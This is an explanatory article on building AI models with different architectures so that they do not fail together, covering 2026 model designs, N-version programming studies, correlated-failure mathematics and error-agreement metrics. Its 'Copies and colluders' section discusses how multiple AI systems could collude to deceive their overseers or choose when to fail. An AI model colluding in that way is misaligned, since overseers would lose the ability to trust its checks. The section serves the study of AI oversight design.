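# Architectural diversity among deep learning models: building different kinds of model so that they do not fail together

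## What an architecture is and why most models share one

Architectural diversity in deep learning means building models on different internal designs, usually so that they will not all fail on the same inputs. Engineers outside AI have long done something similar. The Space Shuttle, for example, had four redundant flight computers that could outvote a faulty one, and a fifth, independent computer as a backup. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose that AI models check one another in much the same way, and they advise against identical copies, which could all fail together. Models that really differ are hard to find, because most capable language models have similar designs and many are similar in other ways too.

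### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which for text represent words and pieces of words called tokens. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. A basic layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W and b hold the weights, and f is the function (a common one turns every negative number into zero). The output y becomes the input of the next layer. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights, in a few cases trillions. Their last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

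The weights start out random, so the model's probabilities are useless at first. Training improves them using training data, which for a language model is mostly text, and a training objective, which scores how wrong the model is. The usual objective is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so the objective penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the score, makes the change and moves on to the next batch of text. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on material such as sample conversations and problems with checkable answers.

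A model's architecture is its fixed plan of computation, which sets how many layers there are, of what kinds, and how they connect. Designers choose it before training begins, and training fills in the weights. Knowing the architecture therefore reveals little about what a model knows. Two models with the same design will know very different things if one is trained on French novels and the other on tax law. But the architecture does determine which calculations the network can perform and which it learns easily. A design's tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others from the same data is called its inductive bias. The case for architectural diversity relies heavily on this tendency, because two designs with different inductive biases might learn different habits from the same text and so make different mistakes.

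The dominant architecture is the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw on stored records of the others. Most modern language models share this architecture and differ in their data, scale, settings and post-training, as the pseudonymous blogger 0xkato (2026) explains in *How LLMs Actually Work*. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) even includes "Transformer-based" in its definition of a large language model, though some of the most popular models of 2026 only partly meet that definition.

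### What "a different model" can mean

Two models that check each other's work may be the same design trained twice. The two training runs start from different random weights, or take the data in a different order, so they end with different weights. deVadoss and Artzt count this as one source of variety, along with different subsets of the data and different architectures. It is the easiest option, but it leaves the models with the most in common.

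Lineage, which is separate from architecture, covers what models share through a common developer, training data, starting weights or teacher (a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate). Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 come from different companies and training runs, so they differ in lineage, but both are transformers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a German-English model that uses the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unmodified but was trained from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens. Models can also share a lineage but differ in architecture. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo Hybrid as almost identical to the institute's earlier Olmo 3 7B apart from the change in architecture.

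Pairs like these are valuable because the two models differ in only one way. Most pairs of models on the market differ in architecture, data and post-training, so when they behave differently, nobody can tell which of these is responsible.

A model's brand name is a poor guide to its origin, because anyone can take a model with public weights, train it a little further and release it under a new name. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* gives two examples from a single week. Cisco's Antares 1B starts from an IBM model, and BTL-3 is a small add-on to one of Alibaba's. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights that appeared between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Some were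 trained further, while others were only compressed or converted to suit particular chips. A buyer who chooses one American model and one Chinese model could therefore end up with two copies of nearly the same weights.

### Shared mistakes and shared concepts

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of relying on similar AI systems, starts with the example of sending three engineers to check a bridge. Suppose all three learned from a textbook with a misprint in its table of steel strengths. Each will approve the same weak beam, and the client will take their agreement as a good sign. Their errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than the engineers' separate error rates would predict. Models can have correlated errors too. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%.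 If both are wrong on the same 6%, their errors are correlated. The more their errors overlap, the less protection the second model gives.

Two systems can also give the same answers while working differently inside. For example, two programs might decide which parcels may travel by air. One sorts goods by what they contain, and has a category for lithium batteries. The other sorts them by what they are for, and has learned that phones and laptops need special handling. They give identical answers for months, until someone posts a musical greeting card with a small lithium cell inside. The first program stops the card, but the second classifies it as stationery and lets it through.

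A model's ontology is the set of concepts into which it divides the world, as far as its internal activity reveals them. The parcel programs had different ontologies, but no test on ordinary parcels would have shown it. This is a reason to examine models' internal activity as well as their scores. Two models with quite different architectures may also have learned the same concepts, in which case they are likely to fail on the same strange parcel.

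### How the transformer became the default

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. The leading language models before it were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, so in training the thousandth step has to wait for the 999 before it. A transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once. Graphics chips are built to do thousands of multiplications in parallel, so developers could train much larger models on much more data. The models kept improving as their size and training data grew, which is what "scaling well" means in this field, and this attracted investment.

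Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, remembers the code behind Llama at Meta in 2022 and 2023 as a "clean, smooth stack" of repeated transformer modules. Software for training and running models developed around this regular structure, and a design that departs from it needs some new software. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has a new type of layer that caused trouble for prefix caching, a standard technique for reusing work when many requests begin with the same text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company wrote its own version of prefix caching and contributed it to vLLM, an open-source program for running models.

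Habit is only part of the reason most models share an architecture. In October 2025, the Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* reported that its mixed design had "for the first time" beaten full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, but it implies that earlier alternatives had fallen short. Late that year, Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable open-weight models were all still transformers. It is hard to tell in hindsight how much the alternatives lagged because of their designs and how much because they had received a fraction of the engineering effort.

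### The models of late 2026

A year later, the models are more varied. Raschka's gallery has 93 entries dated 2026 and labels 28 of them hybrids. A hybrid keeps some attention layers and replaces the rest with recurrent layers, such as the state-space layers of the Mamba family, which store earlier input in a fixed-size memory. Four of the 28, all from the company Liquid AI, instead combine attention with short convolutions (layers that blend only a few neighbouring positions), so 24 are hybrids in the strict sense. At least three of those 24 are Qwen or Kimi models that another developer trained further, so the number of independently trained hybrids is smaller still.

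The table gives the gallery's layer counts for some of the best-known models. It leaves out layers that do not pass information between positions.

| Model | Developer | Released | Attention layers | Recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (larger version) | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 61 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | April 2026 | 60 | 0 |
| 816-billion-parameter model | Meta | October 2026 | 62 | 0 |
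| Trillion-parameter model | Mistral | October 2026 | 72 | 0 |
| GLM-5.4 | Zhipu | November 2026 | 78 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 12 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 24 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 16 | 48 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | August 2026 | 11 | 34 |

You can no longer infer a model's architecture from its developer, so anyone assembling a set of models has to check the exact version of each. Zhipu appears in both halves of the table. Alibaba's main Qwen line consisted of transformers until February 2026, when Qwen3.5 made it hybrid. IBM introduced a hybrid design with Granite 4.0 in October 2025. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* reports that it has nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. But the gallery shows attention in all 64 layers of the 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1, from April 2026.

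Raschka finds the ratio of layers more informative than the word "hybrid", and the table supports this, since the share of attention layers ranges from a fifth in Nemotron 3 Ultra to about a quarter in the other three. All 93 entries use some attention, so a builder who pairs the two most different models in the table still gets a good deal of shared machinery. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternative designs, similarly suggests that state-space layers may complement the transformer instead of replacing it. The transformers have also moved away from the plain Llama stack. Many now restrict which earlier positions a layer can draw on, or compress the stored records, and GLM-5.4 runs its middle layers twice. Whether such a model counts as a variant or a new architecture is partly a matter of taste.

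It is harder to establish which of these models people use. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's stood at 418 million for the year and Meta's at 227 million. But Alibaba's figure covers the whole Qwen family, including the older transformers. Small models also dominate download counts, with those under a billion weights accounting for 83% of all Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, according to 华尔街见闻. There is better evidence that hybrids have gone mainstream in the more than 13,000 likes that Qwen3.8-27B collected in its first month, a record for the platform, as 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), though likes measure enthusiasm more than use.

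All of this concerns models with public weights, whose layers anyone can inspect. OpenAI has released a few such models, including gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists as attention-based. Outsiders cannot inspect the GPT models that OpenAI sells as a service, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so they depend on what the companies choose to publish. *Model architectures*, a guide from the software vendor iCompaas, records only public disclosures for such models and accepts "undisclosed" as an answer. A customer who combines GPT, Claude and Gemini is using models from three developers but may not know how many architectures they have. Unless the developer has stated the design of the specific version, it is safest to record the architecture as unknown and not to claim architectural diversity based on it.

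Most models on the market use attention in varying proportions, so anyone who wants a set of deliberately different models has to find out how to make them differ. They also need to know how much money this will take, how much performance they will lose, and which tools will be missing. And they need evidence that the models also differ in their mistakes and concepts, because two architectures trained on the same text could still be wrong about the same things.

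## When having different models reduces risk

Much of the theory about when different models reduce risk comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. All N versions then run on every input and the majority's answer is used, so a mistake by one team should do no harm. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

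### The missile experiment and its repetition

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from a trusted reference program's.

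Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far too often. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which compares the experiment with a recent repetition. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

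The shared faults turned up in programs from both universities, so bad habits picked up at one of them would not alone explain the faults. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student checked for only one of those values. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes.

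Supporters of N-version programming objected, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally drawn the fairly moderate conclusion that voting may well help, but by less than the independence formula predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that the average group of three voting programs in the experiment was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. However, some groups were less reliable than some individual programs.

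Coding agents, which are AI models that write and test software with little supervision, have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. One very bad program inflates the expected figure, because a program that fails often will sometimes fail alongside others by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7.

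Most of the overlap comes from a single mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a flat triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Three points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though the circle mistake looks like a plain geometry error.

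Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of this drop comes from one program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures and which any two better programs can outvote. The median number of failures was zero for both single programs and groups. None of the Codex programs that passed the initial tests ever failed, so a customer who had picked one of those would have done better than with the average group of three. But all 48 programs had passed the same kind of test, so the customer could not have known which one to pick.

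The 23 models included hybrids from the Qwen3.5 family and transformers such as Gemma 4. But most were commercial models whose designs outsiders cannot inspect, and Ron and colleagues compared agent systems and programming languages, not architectures. The experiment shows that using different developers and languages does not guarantee different mistakes, but not how much using different architectures would have reduced shared mistakes.

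### Why separate work still produces shared failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why even programs written by completely separate teams will fail together. In its model, some inputs are harder than others, and θ(x) is the chance that a program produced by a certain method fails on input x. For a neural network, the method would be the combination of architecture, training data and training recipe. Because training is partly random, two runs are like two separate teams.

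Take one particular input x. If two programs come from the same method but nobody copied anybody, both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Now average this over all inputs, giving more weight to the common ones, and write E for that average. The joint failure rate, meaning the share of inputs on which both programs fail, is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E θ)². Rearranging gives

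E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The term (E θ)² is the product of the two failure rates, which would be the probability that both models fail if their failures were independent. The variance adds to this product and is never negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens in practice.

Suppose that a model from this method fails with probability 0.19 on half of all inputs and 0.01 on the other half, for an average failure rate of 10%. Two independent models with that rate would fail together 1% of the time. But two models from this method fail together on 3.61% of the hard half (0.19²) and 0.01% of the easy half (0.01²), which averages 1.81%. If the first model fails, the input is more likely to have come from the hard half, so the second model's chance of failing rises from 10% to 18.1%.

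The calculation assumes two separate training runs. Two copies of the same trained model share every weight, so they fail together the full 10% of the time, apart from any randomness in how they generate answers.

### What a second method can add

Engineers can also make teams work differently on purpose, for example by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA and θB. On a given input both versions fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

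E[θA θB] = E θA × E θB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to fail where the other does well. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method B in the example fails with probability 0.01 on the half of inputs that is hard for method A and 0.19 on the half that is easy for A. Each method still fails 10% of the time. Both fail together with probability 0.19 × 0.01 on every input, which is 0.19%, about a tenth of the rate for two models from one method. If the same half is hard for both methods, the joint failure rate is 1.81% again, and using a second method doesn't reduce the risk even if its internals are very different.

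Real pairs will probably lie in between. Suppose that B fails with probability 0.15 on A's hard half and 0.05 on the rest. The two difficulty functions differ, and the models fail together 1.45% of the time. This is less often than two models from method A would, but more often than if their failures were independent. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023), which applies the Littlewood-Miller model to image classifiers, therefore goes too far in claiming that methods with different difficulty functions should fail in negatively correlated ways.

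Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 programs, and a negative one only in a somewhat artificial experiment with planted errors. For language models, the sign and size of the covariance must be measured, and most published measurements compare models that differ in more than architecture.

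The formula also shows that adding a weaker model for the sake of variety can increase the risk of joint failure. A mixed pair can never have a higher joint failure rate than both of the corresponding same-method pairs, but it can easily do worse than the better one. For example, suppose method C has the opposite weak spot from A, failing on 20% of A's hard half and 40% of A's easy half. A and C then fail together 2.1% of the time, against 1.81% for two models made by method A, because C is wrong too often overall. Conversely, Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may beat a pair made from the best methods available.

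A majority vote can be less reliable than a single model on inputs that each model is likely to get wrong. If each of three models independently has a 60% chance of failing on an input, at least two of them fail with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions from different methods can do worse in a majority vote than three from one method. Rosales and colleagues formed 364 trios from 14 image classifiers and found that most trios were less accurate when voting than their best member was alone.

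Even with different models, developers can't multiply two failure rates of one in a thousand and claim that the combined system fails once in a million. They have to test the pair together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see a system handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. For one in a million, they would need about 4.6 million demands without a failure.

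### When one failure is enough

So far harm has required both models to fail. In other settings a single failure does the damage. If a company gives two AI agents access to its customer records, it has a data breach as soon as either of them leaks the file. The chance that at least one model fails is

P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail).

The joint failure rate is now subtracted, so lowering it raises the chance that at least one model fails. The table gives the results for pairs of models that each fail 10% of the time.

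| Pair of models | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 10% | 10% |
| Two models from one method | 1.81% | 18.19% |
| Two methods that find the same half hard | 1.81% | 18.19% |
| Two models with independent failures | 1% | 19% |
| Two methods that find opposite halves hard | 0.19% | 19.81% |

Every row of the table has the same number of failures, 20 for every 100 inputs, but diversity spreads them over more inputs. That helps when a second model can catch the first one's mistake, and hurts when nobody is checking and each mistake harms a different person. For the company with the customer records, the safest choice in the table is therefore two copies of the same model.

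The way the builder connects the models often determines whether the system fails only when both models fail or when either one does. Suppose that two models screen payments for fraud, and the bank pays only if both approve. A fraudulent payment gets through only if both models miss it, so diversity helps. But either model can block an honest payment by raising a false alarm. If false alarms follow the same pattern as the failures in the table, two very different models will block slightly more honest customers than two similar ones.

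Some early users of N-version programming accepted that drawback. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg in which two programs calculated the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew had backup procedures. Both designs work only if there is something safe to do when the programs disagree. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a self-driving car in fast traffic may have no safe alternative.

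A majority vote is a compromise between the two extremes, and can be the wrong one. The design that deVadoss and Artzt propose for AI needs at least 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules can tolerate one fault. Adding modules does not help much if two of the four share a mistake. deVadoss and Artzt also describe a car in which four modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while a fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and drives on, which is right if the object is a bag. But if the four modules have all mistaken a person for a bag, the vote overrules the only correct module. Letting any single module stop the car would be safer for pedestrians, but the car would often brake for bags.

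Keeping the teams apart also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against errors in the requirements. Boeing used different processors instead.

### Copies and colluders

The AI safety debate covers both accidental mistakes and models that might pursue goals of their own. One worry is that advanced AI systems will all be much the same. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a developer will deploy many copies of one model instead of training a new one for each job. Competitors will buy access to that model or imitate how it was built. If it has a dangerous flaw, nearly every other system will have the same flaw, and there may be no sound system left to flag it.

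Suppose that every newly trained model has a 10% chance of a hidden dangerous flaw. Ten copies of one model then have a 10% chance of all being flawed. If ten different models have independent flaws, the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 65%. Diversity therefore makes it much more likely that a dangerous model exists, but almost certain that sound models exist too. Whether diversity is safer depends on whether the sound models can contain a flawed one before it does irreversible damage.

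Critics of the worry ask how the systems will be similar, since models can be alike in one respect and different in another. Two models with the same architecture may have had very different post-training, which could matter more for whether they are dangerous. The open models of 2026 have diverged in architecture, yet many descend from the same few sets of weights. Similar systems also do not always cooperate, just as people often fail to coordinate even though their brains are built to much the same plan.

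Some AI safety researchers are more optimistic and want to use models to check one another. Several systems would propose answers and others would look for faults in them, so a deception would succeed only if every critic colluded. Collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as their knowledge, goals and roles become more varied. Restricting the messages they can exchange also helps, as does giving each system one-off tasks so that it cannot establish cooperation with the others over time. On this view, people could get reliable answers from systems they do not trust individually.

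The standard objection is that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain from it, perhaps without communicating, since each could work out what the others would do. Different goals would not prevent this, because parties with different goals often make deals. Defenders of the approach answer that a clever system would also realize that some of the others had been set up as its opponents, and that a conspiracy is risky when any member can expose it. They add that they need only one arrangement to work, whereas the objection has to hold for every possible arrangement. Nobody has settled this for systems far more capable than people. The formulas above are of little help because they assume that one model's failure does not respond to another's, whereas colluding models could choose when to fail.

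Architecture plays a fairly small part in this argument. Two models with different architectures could still collude if they have the same goals and can communicate. Two models trained separately from one design might make good opponents if one is rewarded for exposing the other. Different architectures may make it harder for one model to predict another, but I expect separate information and opposed incentives to matter more.

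A third position is that diversity should replace the search for a perfectly safe model. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes research concluding that perfect alignment, meaning an AI that reliably does what people want, is mathematically impossible. The researchers favour an ecosystem of competing systems that balance and correct one another, and say that agents can influence each other without central control. That influence could also spread bad behaviour, so the proposal needs some reason to expect that agents will correct more bad behaviour than they spread.

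### When everyone relies on the same model

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organizations making decisions with the same algorithm. Suppose two employers each use their own hiring model, each model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and the errors are independent. A vendor then offers both employers a better model that wrongly rejects only 8%. If both switch, each rejects fewer good applicants, but the share rejected by both rises from 1% to 8%, because the two employers now make the same errors.

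The worst harm to the applicant occurs only if both employers get it wrong. Scientific discovery works the same way, since a research community needs only one of its members to find a breakthrough. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues on related grounds that deep discoveries will come from groups of AI agents that think in different ways, rather than from a single outstanding agent.

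The vendor's shared model does make fewer errors in total. For every 100 good applicants who apply to both employers, it makes 16 wrong rejections, while the two separate models make 20. If each error does harm on its own, as it might when a hospital misreads a patient's scan, the more accurate model is better even though its errors all fall on the same people. The benefit of separate models also depends on their making different errors. If both employers had trained their models on the same biased hiring records, the two models might wrongly reject nearly the same 10% of applicants. The employers would then have given up two points of accuracy, and nearly all of those applicants would still be rejected by both.

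## Measuring whether two models fail together

Measuring shared failure takes only the models' answers, so it works even for commercial models whose designs are secret. The first step is to run every model on the same questions and save each answer, along with whether it was right. The next is to count, for each pair of models, how often both were right, only one was right, or both were wrong. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions with four options each:

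| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 870 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 70 |

Both models are 90% accurate, and they are either both right or both wrong on 940 of the 1,000 questions. This 94% agreement overstates how similar they are, because two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. At 99% accuracy, they would agree on 98%. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if their errors are independent.

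### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a score called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For A and B this is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. When two models are equally accurate, a score of 0.67 is what you would see if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on two thirds of the questions and was independent on the rest (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

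The score is harder to interpret when the two models' accuracies differ. Suppose A is 90% accurate and B is 70% accurate, and B fails on every question that A fails on. B is then useless as a backup for A, but error consistency is only 0.41, because the 20% of questions that B alone gets wrong count as disagreement. If one model is perfect and the other is not, the score is always 0. If both are perfect, the formula divides by zero.

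An error consistency of zero is also hard to reach, because some questions are harder than others for almost any model. In the earlier example of a method that fails on 19% of one half of the inputs and 1% of the other, two separate training runs have an error consistency of 0.09. When testing whether a second architecture helps, comparing the mixed pair's error consistency with that of two training runs of the same architecture is more useful than comparing it with zero.

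Two models can have a high score even if they work differently inside. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which produce identical output by different steps. Measuring internal similarity requires access to the models' activity, and a later section covers those measures.

### Same wrong answer, and CAPA

Error consistency ignores which wrong answers the models gave. If model A answers Paris and model B answers Rome when the correct answer is Madrid, that counts as agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes only the questions that both models got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, three are wrong, so models that pick among those at random would match a third of the time. On a test where most questions had ten options, the chance level was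 12.7%.

Suppose A and B gave the same wrong answer on 35 of their 70 shared errors. Their agreement when both are wrong is 50%, above the chance level of 33%. This percentage does not measure how often the models fail together, since a pair with only two shared errors could also score 50%. A high score also does not necessarily mean that the models share a lineage, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

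CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, combines the two ideas. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) keep the formula for κ but count two different wrong answers as disagreement. A and B are both right on 870 questions and give the same wrong answer on 35, so observed agreement is 0.905. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.813, where 1/3 is the chance that two independent models give the same answer when both are wrong. CAPA is (0.905 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.49. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues set the chance of matching on a wrong answer to zero, which would make CAPA 0.50 here.

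That calculation uses only the chosen answers. The full version uses the probability each model gave to every option, and defines observed agreement as the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that have two options each. The first model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models choose the first option each time, which is right on the first question and wrong on the second, so their error consistency is 1. Observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, for an average of 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, which results in a CAPA of only 0.21.

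This low score is partly due to the models' uncertainty. By the same formula, the first model would score 0.49 against itself, because two random draws from its probabilities often differ. It therefore helps to compute each model's score against itself when using the full version, to see how high the scale goes in practice.

### The joint failure rate

The joint failure rate of A and B is 70 / 1,000, or 7%, whereas it would be 1% if their failures were independent. When A is wrong, B is also wrong 70% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a system that always returns one of its members' answers must be wrong whenever all of them are. Because A and B are both wrong 7% of the time, a system that picks between their answers can be at most 93% accurate, however well it picks.

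The table shows how the measures respond when the same 70 shared errors involve more or fewer matching answers.

| Measure | Half match | All match | None match | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on right or wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| Error consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 50% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| CAPA from answers alone | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0 |
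| Joint failure rate | 7% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3.5% | 7% | 0% | 0.3% |

Which row matters most depends on how the models are connected. A system that must always answer is limited by the joint failure rate. If a system can instead stop and call a person whenever the models disagree, much as the Gothenburg railway signals turned red, only the case in the last row is dangerous. Error consistency and CAPA are more useful for comparing pairs of models with similar accuracy than for estimating risk, because neither measures the probability of an accident.

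### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more models, the rates at which pairs fail together, and therefore the average of those rates, do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose that three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each model is wrong on 10, and each pair is wrong together on 4. All three models could be wrong on the same 4 questions, with each model also wrong alone on 6 others. Alternatively, each pair could be wrong together on a different 4 questions, with each model also wrong alone on 2 others, in which case all three are never wrong on the same question.

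| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per model | 10 | 10 |
| Shared errors per pair | 4 | 4 |
| Error consistency of each pair | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All three wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 4 | 12 |

No statistic based only on pairs can distinguish these sets, including the version of CAPA for more than two models, which averages over pairs. In the second set, at least one model is right on every question, so a perfect method of choosing a model for each question would make no errors. But a majority vote makes three times as many errors with the second set as with the first, because two wrong models outvote the correct one on 12 questions. It is therefore best to count failures of the whole system, using the rule that will combine the answers in practice.

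Chen's proof uses a more extreme case, in which three models each fail on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as it would if the failures were independent. All three could still fail together on a quarter of the questions, or never. In a study of 67 models, described in a later section, Chen found that the failures of real sets of models can also differ from what pairwise failure rates would suggest.

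### Bad questions and bad answer keys

Questions that all models get right, or all get wrong, can change the scores a lot even though the models stay the same. Adding 1,000 very easy questions that both models get right to the example halves the joint failure rate to 3.5%, but raises it from 7 to 14 times what independence predicts. Adding 100 questions that both models fail to the original example instead raises error consistency from 0.67 to 0.82. The fourth section after this one covers how much such questions affect comparisons of image models.

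Many of the questions that all models fail have the wrong answer marked as correct. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 66 image classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection that people had since relabelled. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 photographs. Among those where the relabelling was conclusive, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Only 11% were the kind of shared failure that testers look for, where no model recognised the single object in a correctly labelled picture.

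Tests of language models have the same problem, and faulty grading adds to it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check questions that a leading model had apparently failed on every attempt. On three of the benchmarks, the physicists blamed the question, the reference answer or the grader in 148 of 152 cases. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. A fault like this can make two models that both answered correctly appear to fail together.

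When many models give the same "wrong" answer, the question or its answer key may be faulty. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found 160 questions in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro that all 37 models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven cases the key was wrong or several options were correct. But models can also share a misconception. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Independent evidence supported the view that the first question's label was wrong, the second question was ambiguous, and on the third the models had apparently been misled by a wrong option.

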